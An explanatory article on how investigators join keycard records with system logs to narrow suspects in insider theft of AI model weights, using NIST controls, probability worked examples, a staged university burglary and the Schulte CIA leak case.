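# Keycard records and system logs as evidence of insider theft of AI model weights

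## What are keycard records and system logs, and who counts as an insider?

Organisations routinely keep keycard records and authentication logs about the people who work in them. A keycard record is the entry a door reader makes when someone holds a card to it, and an authentication log is a computer system's record of logins. After an intrusion or a leak, investigators often join the two, matching them by person and time. The join gives them one timeline of who was in the building while a given account was active.

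Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, also keep both kinds of record. Their most valuable property is a set of computer files, which an insider could copy. An insider is anyone, such as an employee, a contractor or a supplier's technician, whom an organisation has given access to its premises or systems. Whether door and login records could identify an insider who copied the files depends a good deal on what the records contain, which is less than one might assume.

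### Model weights

A trained AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. In a study of how developers might protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) named only two other things that a thief with a copy of the weights would need to run the model. One is computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights themselves.

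Producing the numbers costs far more. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the cost of developing closed models, whose weights the developer keeps to itself, at hundreds of millions of dollars. A copy is therefore worth stealing for commercial reasons alone. Theft is also a safety risk. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights or close to them, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and redistribute an unrestricted version.

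According to the *International AI Safety Report*, there was no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, citing press reports about Meta and the French company Mistral, counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. These statements are compatible because a leak is not necessarily a theft. Through at least 2025, then, there was no public investigation of a confirmed weight theft that could show how well any kind of record works as evidence.

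RAND put the size of frontier models' weights in the terabytes (a terabyte is a thousand gigabytes) and expected it to grow, which in its view makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. The weights also have to stay within reach of a network, because customers use the models online. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, says developers tend to train models on purpose-built clusters of machines that they control tightly, then serve them from many places, including rented chips and shared data centres. The weights may also be stored separately from the rest of a company's work. OpenAI says, in AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), that its main shared store of code does not contain them.

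Most people who work on a model do so from an office or from home and reach the cluster over a network. Keycard readers at the data centre log the technicians who service the machines, while those at the office log the researchers and engineers who use them. An engineer authorised to handle the weights might never enter the building that holds them, and passes no keycard reader at all when working from home. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide* reported in September 2026 that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had updated its guide with new material on how hybrid and remote work change an organisation's control over physical and digital access.

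### What a door reader records

A typical entry might read "card 20417, north entrance, 08:52, access granted." Door reports at Stanford University, for example, list who received access, at which door and at what time, as well as when a door unlocked on a schedule and whether someone forced it open (Stanford University IT, 2025). Administrators can filter such events by person, place and period, according to the Security Industry Association (2024), a trade body, so they can retrieve one employee's movements for a week in minutes.

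The US Department of Energy's glossary definition *Valid Card Reader* describes the event as an authorised card "presented by a user who is authorized access at that door at that time". The log entry shows only the card, the door and the time, so investigators have to infer that the right person was holding the card. That inference is usually sound. If a door is unlocked on a schedule, people can walk through without creating a log entry.

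Exits are a larger gap. Many doors have a reader on the outside only, and people leave by pushing a handle or pressing a button. If an engineer's card opened the north entrance at 08:52 and someone used an account inside the building at 19:30, an entry-only record supports the claim that the engineer came in that day. It does not support the claim that the engineer was still there. Data centres tend to be stricter. Splunk's *Secure facilities access auditing*, documentation from a company that sells log-analysis software, works through badge data from a secure room in which each event carries an "in" or an "out". With both, an investigator can compute how long a person stayed. (The same worked example replaces badge numbers with the labels "Customer Card" and "Datacenter Staff", which suits a routine audit. An investigator would need to go back to the raw data.)

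Neither sort of door yields any information about what the person did inside.

### What an authentication log records

The matching system log entry might record the named account, the machine (workstation 114), the time (09:07), the login method (password and security key) and the result (success).

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the standard American statement of what such records should contain. Security staff usually cite it by its number, SP 800-53. Under SP 800-53, each record should establish what type of event occurred, when and where, its source, its outcome, and the identity of any person, process or object involved. Time stamps should use Coordinated Universal Time or state their offset from it, because two records that disagree about the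 time by an hour will produce a false timeline.

NIST lets each organisation choose which events it logs, but the organisation must explain why its choice is adequate for after-the-fact investigations. In one of NIST's examples, an organisation may want systems that can log every file access but have this logging turned on only in specific circumstances, because it burdens performance. When it is off, the login record will show that an engineer connected to the cluster on Tuesday morning, but no record will show which files the engineer opened during that session.

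The identity field also needs care, because it may name a service account, which is used by software rather than a particular person, or a group account, which several people share. NIST treats the individual identities behind a group account as additional information that an organisation may choose to log. Even a log entry for a personal account, like a keycard record, shows only that somebody presented the right credentials.

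### Detection, attribution and proof

Investigators can use these records for three purposes that are easily confused. Detection means finding out that something happened. Attribution means establishing who did it. Proof in court means showing that the person did it, with evidence the defence can test. In a criminal trial, that proof must be beyond reasonable doubt.

To detect insider theft, software can continuously compare keycard records with system logs and raise an alert when they conflict, for example when an employee's account is used at an office workstation on a day when their keycard has opened no doors. In Security Management's *The Benefit of Converging Physical Security Data with Insider Threat Programs*, Joshua Douglas argues that employees who plan to take intellectual property often change their hours and movements before their digital behaviour becomes unusual. Douglas cites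 no study and is an executive at a company that sells physical screening systems, so the claim deserves some caution. He also says that a single late-night badge event means little and that departures from a person's routine do not prove malicious intent.

In attribution, the investigator already knows of an act and wants to narrow the candidate set, the people who could have committed it given the evidence so far. If the act required someone to be in a particular place, the join removes from the set anyone who was demonstrably elsewhere.

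In court, the same timeline serves as corroboration. It can place a defendant at the site and undercut the claim that someone else was using the account, but it cannot show what the defendant intended. The records must also withstand scrutiny, so NIST asks that tools that condense logs into reports leave the original content and time order unaltered. A door entry paired with a login entry falls well short of NIST's separate and far more demanding control for non-repudiation, which calls for "irrefutable evidence that an individual (or process acting on behalf of an individual)" performed an action. NIST mentions digital signatures and digital message receipts as techniques for providing that evidence.

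A recent case at OpenAI shows detection, attribution and proof as separate steps, although it concerns a hidden microphone and not model weights. Staff detected the device on September 30, 2026, when they found it behind a television in an executive conference room, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Attribution took more evidence, which ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes from the criminal complaint. The room had no camera when the device was installed, but cameras elsewhere in the offices had recorded one engineer near the room about half a dozen times that month, though the engineer had no authority to use it. The company then added a camera, which the FBI says filmed the engineer entering the room and checking behind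 the television. The allegations in the complaint have not been proven, since no court has ruled on them.

The earlier footage provided roughly the same evidence a keycard record would have, that the person was near this place on these dates. That was suggestive, but the later footage was much stronger evidence because it showed what the person did.

### Converged security and the NIST control

In most organisations, guards and facilities staff hold the keycard records, and the IT department holds the system logs. Security professionals call security "converged" when one team or one system handles both. CISA's *Security Convergence* (2022), a federal best-practice document, says that separate authorities often control physical and digital security in US agencies, and that this reduces an agency's overall security. It also says that the two are only partly separate, since electronic door systems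 run on the same IT infrastructure as everything else.

Official advice continues to favour combining physical security and cybersecurity. In January 2026 CISA published guidance on assembling insider-threat teams that, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases New Guidance on Assembling Multi-Disciplinary Insider Threat Management Teams*, combine the two with personnel awareness and community partnerships. Practice seems to lag behind this advice. Douglas writes that door logs do not routinely reach the software that insider-threat teams use, and that in most organisations the two teams do not talk until there is an incident to investigate.

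In control AU-6(6), "Correlation with Physical Monitoring", NIST asks organisations to correlate their audit records with information from monitoring physical access, so that they can better identify "suspicious, inappropriate, unusual, or malevolent activity". NIST also makes the appropriately modest claim that combining a person's identity for access to a system with information that the person was at the facility at the time "may be useful in investigations".

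Open Security Architecture, a public reference site for security controls, lists the control in the "High" baseline, the set of safeguards for systems whose compromise would do the most serious damage. Federal agencies must follow the catalogue. Private AI developers don't have to by default, but they can adopt it voluntarily or agree to it in a contract.

### Four kinds of insider

CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* describes an insider broadly as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its examples include a person with a badge, such as a custodian or repair person, and someone the organisation has given a computer or network access. A badge and a login give different permissions, and many people have only one of them. For theft of model weights, it helps to sort insiders by what they can reach.

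Some insiders have access to the weights as part of their job. This group may be smaller than the research staff because, as RAND notes, most uses of a model do not require reading the full file. An engineer may be able to run a model through an interface that does not expose the weights. For those who can read the file, the login record shows their own account taking a permitted action.

Other insiders, such as a technician or cleaner at a data centre, may have a card that opens the door to the machines but no account on any of them. Door records matter most for these people, since they may leave no login to examine. The OpenAI case is similar in that the alleged act was physical, in a room the engineer had no authority to enter. The company said it had no indications that the engineer had improperly accessed or exfiltrated model weights (exfiltrating them means moving them out of the owner's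 systems).

When an insider uses a colleague's login, the account in the log belongs to an innocent person. Door records can help to show that the colleague wasn't responsible. If the colleague's card was used in another building at the time, suspicion moves to whoever was near the workstation.

Finally, an insider may help an outsider. CISA calls this a collusive threat and says it frequently involves criminals who recruit someone inside to enable fraud, espionage or the theft of intellectual property. The insider's part may be small, and the act that investigators find in the logs may be the outsider's. These groups overlap, since a person with access to the weights can also be working for someone else.

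The practice of matching keycard records with system logs developed around intruders and misused logins, where someone uses an account that isn't theirs and a mismatch between door and login reveals this. An insider who is authorised to use the weights, and does so at their usual desk during their usual hours, produces no mismatch, and neither does an honest colleague. The question is whether matching the two records can still help to identify an authorised thief.

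## How does joining the two records narrow a list of suspects?

An investigator who joins keycard records to system logs starts from the act, such as the copying of a file, and works back to the people who could have done it. Starting with people who behaved oddly can go badly wrong. Eberle, Holder and Graves (2009), in *Detecting Employee Leaks Using Badge and Network IP Traffic*, looked for odd behaviour in data from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *IEEE VAST 2009 Challenge*, a contest in which a fictitious embassy employee leaks information to a criminal organisation. Their software learned the usual pattern of staff movements and network use from a month of badge and traffic records, then flagged departures from it. The team came to suspect employee 38, who had followed colleagues into the classified area without swiping a card, sent network traffic with no record of entry, and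 worked at weekends and odd hours.

Neither employee 38 nor anyone else on the team's list was the spy. The team had assumed that nobody used a colleague's computer, but the spy did, and two of the people whose computers the spy used ended up on the list. Eberle and colleagues suggested that it might work better to find the suspicious network activity first, then identify the employees it involved, and then build a timeline of who could have reached the computers. Investigators who already know of a suspicious act follow much the same order.

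### Fixing the time of the act

The investigator gets the time of the act (a file read, say, or a large transfer) from its entry in the system logs. If the act has no entry, the investigator takes the earliest and latest times it could have happened. Narrowing this window is worth a lot of effort, because far fewer innocent people pass through a floor in twenty minutes than in a day.

For *A Framework for Data-Driven Physical Security and Insider Threat Detection*, Mavroeidis, Vishi and Jøsang (2018) staged a series of insider incidents at the University of Oslo's informatics department and gave students the logs to investigate. In one incident, the student knew only that somebody had entered office 9165 while its occupant was away, between 19:24 and 08:32 the next morning. One query of the keypad log for the office door narrowed the time of entry from those thirteen hours to one minute,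 22:45.

Logs sometimes hold two times for the same event. *SoK* (Heinzl and Nissl, 2026), a survey of how intrusion detection systems handle time, calls them event time and observation time. Event time is when the action occurred, according to the clock of the device that recorded it, and observation time is when the record reached the system that collects the logs. The investigator needs the event time, because a network fault can delay a batch of records and make their observation times hours late.

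### Matching cards and accounts to people

Before comparing the records, the investigator has to link each card number and account name to a person. Splunk's procedure for auditing secure rooms uses two lookup tables, one matching reader numbers to rooms and the other matching card numbers to people. For computer accounts, Micro Focus' *Example Overview*, a manual for log-monitoring software, describes a list that links each person's login names, e-mail address and phone number to a single identifier. The tables and the list should be the versions in use on the day of the theft, because organisations reissue cards and rename accounts.

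Joining the records can drop people from the list of suspects without anyone deciding to clear them. Microsoft's *Set up a connector to import physical badging data* explains how to load door events into the company's insider-risk software. The organisation must already have matched each cardholder to an account, and the import skips any record whose e-mail address it cannot validate. A supplier's technician who has a card but no account would therefore be missing. Someone who left last month might also be missing, because the software covers departed staff only if the organisation also connects its personnel data, according to Microsoft's *Identify priority physical assets for Insider Risk Management policies*. A simple precaution is to count the cards in the raw door data and the people in the joined table, and account for the difference.

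### Correcting the clocks

Door controllers and computers keep time separately, so their clocks may differ. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers in which only about 74% were within ten seconds of a reference clock. Those were public servers nearly two decades ago, so the figure is a poor guide to a well-run company today, but it shows why an investigator should measure clock error rather than assume there is none.

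If one clock may be wrong by up to δ₁ and the other by up to δ₂, the investigator can be sure which of two events came first only when

difference between the timestamps > δ₁ + δ₂

Suppose a door controller's clock may be wrong by up to 60 seconds and a workstation's by up to 5. The controller records a card opening the door at 19:31:10, and the workstation records a login at 19:31:50. The 40-second gap is smaller than the combined error of 65 seconds, so the login may have come before the door opened, in which case someone other than the cardholder logged in.

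An investigator can easily correct a constant clock error by opening the door with a test card while watching a reference clock, then subtracting the offset. But this measures the offset on the day of the test, and clocks drift, so it is better to use an event from the night under investigation whose true time is known independently. Time zones cause larger errors that are easier to spot. Microsoft's import format uses Coordinated Universal Time, so a card swipe at 19:30 on a summer Tuesday in San Francisco is dated Wednesday, and a search for Tuesday's events will miss it.

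### Turning door events into presence

The investigator also needs to know how long each person stayed. Door records show this directly if they include both entries and exits. If they include only entries, the investigator has to work out from other traces when the person left. For example, a print job the person released at 18:40 suggests they were still in the building then, and a login from home at 20:15 suggests they had left by that time. For a theft between those times, the investigator can't tell whether the person was still inside, so they stay on the list of suspects.

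The next step is to keep everyone whose stay overlaps the window of the act, with an allowance for clock error. If a person was present from s to e, the act happened between a and b, and the clocks may disagree by δ, the person stays in the set when

s − δ ≤ b and e + δ ≥ a

Suppose the window runs from 19:20 to 19:40 and the clocks behind the two records may differ by up to a minute. Someone who left at 19:19:30 is still a suspect, but someone who left at 18:50 can be ruled out if the exit record is right.

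The investigator then compares these stays with sessions, the periods between login and logout. How to interpret the comparison depends largely on whether the user logged in at the machine's own keyboard (a console login) or over a network.

| | Account owner's card is inside | Account owner's card is not inside |
|---|---|---|
| Console login | Consistent: the owner probably logged in | Contradiction: the owner entered without a record, or someone else used the account |
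| Remote login from outside | Contradiction: the owner left without a record, or someone else used the account | Consistent: the owner was probably working from home, and the door records add little |

### Rules that catch contradictions

Security teams often write detection rules that flag the two contradictions in the table, and an investigator can run the same rules on old records.

A Micro Focus manual describes software that sends an alert when someone logs in to a server in a locked room that no card has opened. The software also checks that the cardholder and the login account match, which catches someone who enters with a stolen card and then logs in under a different name. The manual assumes that the organisation bans remote logins to these servers. Without a ban, the alert goes off every time an engineer logs in remotely, which is how engineers normally reach a cluster of machines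 that holds model weights.

When someone logs in at an office console but has no entry record, the most likely innocent explanation is that a colleague held the door. Splunk's *Protecting Your Assets* suggests comparing the number of people who used their cards to enter an office with the number logged in to its network, which gives a rough idea of how many followed someone else in. The investigator will later need this to estimate how often the door records miss a person.

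Splunk also recommends checking for remote sessions by people whose keycard records show them inside the building. Staff outside the office usually connect through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link to the company's systems. If an engineer's card entered at 08:52 and a VPN session under the engineer's name begins at 11:00 from a home internet address, someone else may have the password, or the engineer may have gone home for lunch through a door that doesn't record exits. The check therefore depends on reliable exit records.

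A third rule, known as impossible travel, compares two uses of the same card or account at distant places. SecurityInfoWatch's *From Entry Control to Risk Control* gives the example of one card at two sites 400 miles apart within an hour. The software divides the distance by the time between the events and raises an alert if the speed is higher than anyone could travel. Allowing for clock error, the lowest speed consistent with the records is

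distance ÷ (time between the events + δ₁ + δ₂)

Clock errors hardly matter when the buildings are 400 miles apart. Even if each clock were off by a minute, the cardholder would still have had to average 387 miles an hour from door to door. But if the buildings are half a mile apart and the swipes are two minutes apart, the same errors halve the minimum speed from 15 miles an hour to a jogging pace of 7.5.

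Computer security teams used impossible travel for logins well before anyone proposed it for doors. Splunk calls its version the "superman" rule and gives the example of a login in Reston, Virginia, followed shortly by one in McKinney, Texas. The login version has a weakness because software infers the location from a network address, and Security Risk Advisors' *Impossible Travel* warns that some logs report that address inaccurately. The door version avoids this problem because card readers are in fixed locations.

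Even so, two distant swipes do not show which one the real cardholder made. In Security Management's *Impossible Travel Detection*, Brandon Arcement lists other traces that could help locate an employee, such as the Wi-Fi network they joined, a cafeteria order or a travel booking. Arcement is an executive at SwiftConnect, an access-control company, and gives no figures for how often the rule catches anyone.

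A contradiction that survives these checks tends to clear the account's owner and point to whoever could have reached the machine. Eberle and colleagues say they missed the embassy spy partly because they never searched for computers used while their owners were out of the area.

### The rules in a staged burglary

The Oslo incident shows how the rules and the manual search work together. In the script, an employee called V entered the building at 22:41 with a colleague, K, on K's card. V had apparently learned the office passcode of a third colleague, P, by watching P type it. V went up to P's office, used the passcode to open it, and took a flash drive containing unpublished research. V had hoped to leave on K's card too, but K had gone, so V had to swipe out.

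When the researchers ran their rules, they found three contradictions. Somebody had used P's passcode with no record of P entering the building, V's device had joined the Wi-Fi with no record of V entering, and V's card had been used to leave a building it had never been used to enter.

The student who investigated reached the same answer by hand. After fixing the time at 22:45, the student searched for cards that had left the eighth or ninth floor between then and 06:00 and found only V's, at 22:47. V's other records for the day showed no card entry, only the Wi-Fi login near the entrance. The student then looked for anyone whose card had opened the door within 30 seconds of that login, and found K.

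After an hour's training, all eleven students identified the insiders in the scenarios they were given. Ten students worked on one scenario each, and the eleventh worked on all ten. The result is encouraging but limited, because Mavroeidis and colleagues had scripted an insider for the students to find. In this case, V was also the only person to leave those floors all night. On a weekday afternoon, the same query might have returned sixty names.

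### How much presence counts for

When the join leaves many names, the investigator needs a way to rank them. Forensic scientists measure the strength of a piece of evidence with the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the person is the thief ÷ probability of the evidence if the person is not

A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is worthless, and a ratio below 1 points away from the person. The ratio updates the odds by Bayes' rule:

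odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Odds are another way to write a probability. One chance in 300 is odds of 1 to 299.

Slooten and Meester (2012), in *Forensic identification*, work through the standard textbook case, known as the island problem. One of the N + 1 inhabitants of an island has committed a crime, and the police know that the criminal has a certain trait. Each inhabitant has the trait with probability p. The police test an inhabitant at random and find the trait. The likelihood ratio is 1/p, and the probability that this person is the criminal is

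1 ÷ (1 + Np)

Np is the expected number of innocent people with the trait. If Np is 39, about 40 people fit, including the guilty one, and the probability that a given person among them is guilty is 1 in 40. When the two records are joined, the trait is having been at the relevant place at the relevant time.

In a hypothetical case, 300 people have valid access to a floor. Between 19:20 and 19:40, someone on the floor used a shared account to copy a protected file, and the log doesn't record which machine was used. Before looking at the door records, the investigator assigns each of the 300 the same probability of being the thief, 1/300 or about 0.33%. The door records show 40 of the 300 on the floor during that window. The records are imperfect, and the investigator estimates a 0.95 probability that they would show the thief's presence if the thief was there.

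Roughly 39 of the 299 innocent people appear in the records, so the probability that an innocent person appears is about 0.13. The likelihood ratio for each of the 40 people in the records is therefore 0.95 ÷ 0.13, or about 7.3. That raises the odds of guilt from 1:299 to about 1:41, or a probability of about 2.4%. For each of the other 260, the ratio is 0.05 ÷ 0.87, or about 0.06, and the probability falls to about 0.02%.

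Dividing each group's probability by its size gives the same figures more quickly. There is a 95% chance that the thief is among the 40 people on the record, so each of them has about a 2.4% chance of being the thief. The other 260 share the remaining 5%.

So a ratio of 7.3, which sounds substantial, leaves every person on the list about 98% likely to be innocent. How far the join gets depends mostly on how many innocent people were there at the time:

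| People the records place on the floor | Probability for each of them | Probability for each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (late at night) | 24% | 0.02% |
| 40 (early evening) | 2.4% | 0.02% |
| 200 (midday) | 0.48% | 0.05% |

At midday the join has achieved almost nothing, although the door records are exactly as accurate as they were at night.

The fact that only 13% of innocent people were on the floor does not make anyone who was there 87% likely to be guilty. The likelihood of guilt also depends on how many other people would match the evidence. Slooten and Meester recount an American criminal case, *People v. Collins*, in which the prosecution estimated that only one couple in twelve million would match the eyewitnesses' description. The jury convicted the couple who did match, but the verdict was later overturned, essentially because of the statistical reasoning.

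### Adding a second piece of evidence

The investigator can narrow the list with another record. Suppose workstation logs show that 5 of the 40 had an unlocked workstation during the window, and that the thief would have had one with probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 allows for a thief who used somebody else's machine, the possibility that the embassy team left out. The five now share 90% of the 95%, or 85.5%, which is about 17% each. The other 35 people on the floor drop to about 0.27% each, slightly below where they started.

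Joining the records has greatly narrowed the search, from 300 people to five who together account for most of the probability. But each of the five is still about 83% likely to be innocent, and there is a 14.5% chance that none of them is the thief. Unless the building was nearly empty, joining the records usually ranks people without singling one out.

People who are on the floor are much more likely to have an unlocked workstation than people who are at home, so the two records are not independent. The calculation therefore compares the five with the 40 who were present. An investigator who compared them with all 300 would count their presence twice. The likelihood ratio for the workstation would be 54 (0.9 ÷ 5/300), and multiplying it by the 7.3 from the door records would give each of the five a probability of about 57%. That is impossible if there was only one thief, because the five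 probabilities would add up to more than 100%.

### What the calculation assumes

These figures depend on four assumptions. One is that the records are independent once presence is taken into account. Another is that there was only one thief. If two people acted together, clearing one suspect no longer raises the probability for the rest, and someone who was nowhere near the file may have let in the person who copied it.

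Joining the records narrows the list only if the thief may have been physically present. If there is a 50% chance that the act came over the network, from someone whose location was unrelated to it, the chance that the thief appears in the records falls from 0.95 to about 0.54, and each of the 40 people who appear there has only about a 1.4% chance of being the thief. If the act certainly came over the network, the likelihood ratio is 1 and everyone's chance stays at 0.33%.

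Finally, the investigator must know when the act happened. If the log shows only the day, the investigator has to count everyone who came to the floor that day, and the early-evening figures are then no better than the midday ones, and possibly worse. A different calculation would be needed for a theft spread over many occasions, or for one by someone with permission to copy the file, whose login and presence are both routine.

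The starting figure of 1/300 is also open to objection. Slooten and Meester use equal starting probabilities to compare formulas, but think a court probably could not accept calculations based on them as evidence. *Assessing forensic evidence by computing belief functions* (2015) calls it unreasonable to give an individual any probability of guilt merely for belonging to a population. It proposes using belief functions instead, which give the population as a whole a belief of one and start each member at zero. The objection is serious in a trial, but it matters much less to an investigator deciding whose footage to watch first, because equal starting figures only mean that nobody gets extra attention before the evidence is in.

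The odds also depend on how someone became a suspect, as Slooten and Meester show. Running the join on all 300 people keeps this problem small. If a manager instead looks up one distrusted employee and finds that they were on the floor, the manager doesn't see that 39 other people were there too, and the match seems like much stronger evidence than it is.

The probabilities of 0.95 and 0.9 are invented for the example, and an organisation would have to estimate its own, for instance from Splunk's comparison of headcounts. Published research offers little help with this. Laboratories in many countries report likelihood ratios for DNA, glass and voices, and the European network of forensic institutes encourages the practice, but according to *Forensic Activity Classification Using Digital Traces from iPhones* (2025), work on digital traces has focused on single quantities such as location or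 distance. In insider-threat research, *Insider Threat Detection Using GCN and Bi-LSTM* (2025) trains and tests a detector on Carnegie Mellon University's synthetic CERT data. The paper lists logins, file access, e-mails and connected devices among the event types in that data, but not door entries.

### Checking the ranking

The investigator can use the ranking to decide where to look next. They can review twenty minutes of footage from around five desks, but can't feasibly follow 300 people through a building. They should look for everyone on the floor, not just the five suspects, because the join misses anyone without a door record. If a camera shows one of the five at a coffee machine for the whole window, that person comes off the list and the others move up.

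Odd behaviour needs to be interpreted cautiously. TAMU-CC's *PE-6 Monitoring Physical Access*, a university security rule, lists several kinds of suspicious behaviour: visits outside normal hours, repeated visits to unfamiliar areas, unusually long stays and doors used out of sequence. Each can be a reason to ask questions, but it is evidence of who did a particular act only if it is more common among thieves than among innocent colleagues. Employee 38 at the embassy fitted several of these descriptions.

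Interviews can then supply what neither record contains, such as whether someone lent a card, held a door or left a screen unlocked. In the Oslo burglary, the student could work out that K's card had let V into the building, but an investigator would still have had to ask K why.

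## What did the records contribute in three investigations?

The researchers scripted the Oslo burglary, including who the culprit was. Court papers from three American cases show what investigators got from the same kinds of records when the events were not staged. In the first case, a CIA programmer copied the agency's hacking tools in 2016. In the second, an Apple engineer took files from a secret car project in 2018. In the third, prosecutors accuse an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recorder in a conference room in September 2026, but the case has not yet gone to trial.

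Door records do not seem to have first identified the suspect in any of the three investigations. At the CIA, they helped investigators determine who had typed a set of commands, out of the several people who could have. At Apple, they confirmed a suspicion about one man and contradicted his denial. In the OpenAI case, the published accounts of the complaint describe cameras and software logs but no keycard records.

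These cases also make the records look more useful than they are overall, because when the records can't link a theft to anyone, there is no defendant and so there are no court papers.

### Joshua Schulte and the CIA's hacking tools

WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, began releasing the CIA's hacking tools on March 7, 2017. The files had left the agency almost eleven months earlier. Joshua Schulte developed such tools at the CIA from 2012 to 2016 and for a time also administered one of the servers the developers used, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Shulte Sentenced to 40 Years in Prison*.

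The agency had trouble with Schulte well before it knew of any theft. It moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to restore his control of a project he had lost in the move. Managers noticed, warned him, and ordered the developers to hand over their administrator rights to another division. By then Schulte had already opened an administrator session on one of the servers, which he later used.

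The FBI had its first search warrant on March 13, 2017, six days after the first release, according to *Schulte Timeline*, a chronology that the national-security blog emptywheel compiled largely from court filings. A prosecutor told the court in January 2018 that the government "immediately had enough evidence" to make Schulte a target. Schulte was a former administrator with a grievance and a recent warning, so he was an obvious person to investigate first, regardless of what the door records contained.

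At least those records still existed when WikiLeaks published. An organisation that deletes its door data after 90 days would by then have had none from the time of the theft to match with its system logs.

### Eighty-five minutes in April 2016

The theft involved Confluence, a program in which the developers kept shared pages. It ran on a virtual machine, which is a computer that exists as software on a larger server. An administrator can save the state of such a machine as a snapshot and later return the machine to that state. On April 16, 2016, the agency had tried to remove Schulte's administrator rights. Four days later, by emptywheel's chronology, this happened:

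| Time on April 20 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:58 | E-mail to staff about changes to the servers |
| 17:30 | New snapshot of the Confluence machine |
| 17:35 | Return of the machine to its state on April 16 |
| 17:42 | Copying of a backup dated March 3 |
| 17:43 | Copying of a database dated March 3 |
| 18:51 | Return of the machine to the 17:30 snapshot |
| 18:55 | Deletion of the 17:30 snapshot |

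Reverting the system to its April 16 state restored permissions that Schulte had since lost, which gave him access to the backups. The sequence took 85 minutes from the creation of the first snapshot to its deletion, an unusually exact window for investigators.

In the chronology, Schulte carries out every step from 17:30 on, but the server logs could not establish that without the badge records. According to emptywheel's *Judge Crotty Declares a Mistrial in Joshua Schulte Case*, Schulte was alone in the vault where he worked, a secure room with controlled entry, when the reversion commands were entered on his computer. The Justice Department also says the theft happened after the other developers had left the office.

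Very few innocent people would have been alone with that workstation during those minutes, so the likelihood ratio is far higher here than on a busy floor.

### Why the logins were not enough

The developers shared passwords, which weakened the login records as proof of identity. Steve Bellovin, the defence's technical expert, explained in a declaration quoted by emptywheel that anyone with a working user name and password for the Confluence machine could reach the backups. One account on that machine had the user name "confluence", and its password was on a web page that everyone in the group could open. A colleague identified at trial only as Michael could therefore have logged in on April 20 and reached the same files.

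Prosecutors replied with logs from the larger server on which the Confluence machine ran. They said nobody else was using that server's root password, which gives complete control, during the reversion. This was a good answer about the server but only a partial one about the Confluence machine, because the return to the 17:30 snapshot had deleted that machine's own logs from the period.

The most direct record was missing and the account's password was common knowledge, so it mattered a great deal who was physically in the room. The badge evidence could rule out other people at Schulte's keyboard, but not someone who connected to the Confluence machine from elsewhere in the building. To rule that out, the prosecution relied on the surviving server logs and on evidence that the commands came from Schulte's workstation.

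The badge records also showed that Schulte was the last person to leave the vault on April 18 and April 20. On the 18th he failed to log in to Confluence at 11:08, logged in to the server as root four minutes later, and wrote to a colleague at 12:59 that his permissions seemed to have vanished overnight. That evening he looked through log files on the server until 19:44. Prosecutors treated this as reconnaissance for the theft.

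Schulte's leaving last on both evenings is suspicious only if it was unusual for him, since someone who locks up every night would also have locked up on the night of the theft. According to emptywheel, those were the only days he left last, although that claim may cover only his final seven months at the CIA.

Schulte's Google records, which came from outside the office, connected him with the copying more personally and supplied evidence that door readers and server logs could not. On April 12 and 13 he searched for ways to copy all the files in a set of folders. At 03:20 on May 1 he searched for a way to verify that a one-terabyte file had transferred correctly.

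### A shifting count of administrators

The badge evidence picked one person out of a group, so its strength depended on who was in the group. At first the FBI worked from a figure of three system administrators on the developers' network. On April 5, 2017, about three weeks after the first warrant, it learned that the number might be higher or lower.

The number of possible suspects can greatly affect how strongly badge evidence implicates one person. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that the evidence is 50 times more probable if a person is the thief than if not. With three equally likely administrators, it raises the probability that a particular one is the thief from 33% to 96%. If the suspects are instead 30 equally likely colleagues who all know a shared password, the probability rises from about 3% to 63%.

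Schulte's lawyers challenged the accuracy of the early warrant applications. One of them told the court in January 2018 that many of the facts behind the search warrants were "just flat inaccurate", and that the government had admitted some of the errors in its third or fourth application. In September 2018 prosecutors sent the defence a letter correcting details in the initial applications.

Investigators need to date the theft as carefully as they identify suspects. The thief copied the backup on April 20, but the backup itself dated from March 3. Someone with only the files on WikiLeaks could have worked out roughly when the backup was made, which gives only the earliest possible date for the theft. An investigator who then pulled the badge records for the first week of March would have had an accurate list of who was in the building, but for evenings nearly seven weeks too early. The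 server records were needed to establish that the copying happened on April 20.

### What the jurors asked

Schulte's first trial on the theft took place in New York in early 2020. During deliberations, the jurors sent the judge about 25 notes. Several of their questions, which emptywheel collected, concerned the badge evidence.

In one note, the jurors asked for Schulte's badge times on April 20 in a simpler format, like another exhibit's, and the court gave them one. In the next, they asked about entries in a different exhibit that recorded a computer being locked and unlocked. They wanted to know whether the computer was locking itself and what someone was unlocking, which no witness had explained. The distinction matters to an investigator because a workstation may lock itself after some idle minutes, which suggests only that nobody was using it, whereas unlocking it normally takes a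 person with the right credentials.

The jurors also wanted to know whether April 18 and 20 were the only times in 2016 that Schulte had been the last to leave the vault. They had recognized that his leaving last on those days was weak evidence unless they knew how often he did so.

With other questions, the jurors seem to have been testing whether someone else could have done it. They asked what happens to the log files when a person logs out of a virtual machine, and where investigators had found a former administrator's digital key, a file that works as a login credential. Schulte kept the key in his own directory and had used it on April 20, but a witness had said under defence questioning that colleagues could easily open one another's directories. emptywheel thinks the jurors were considering Michael or another culprit, which is a reasonable guess.

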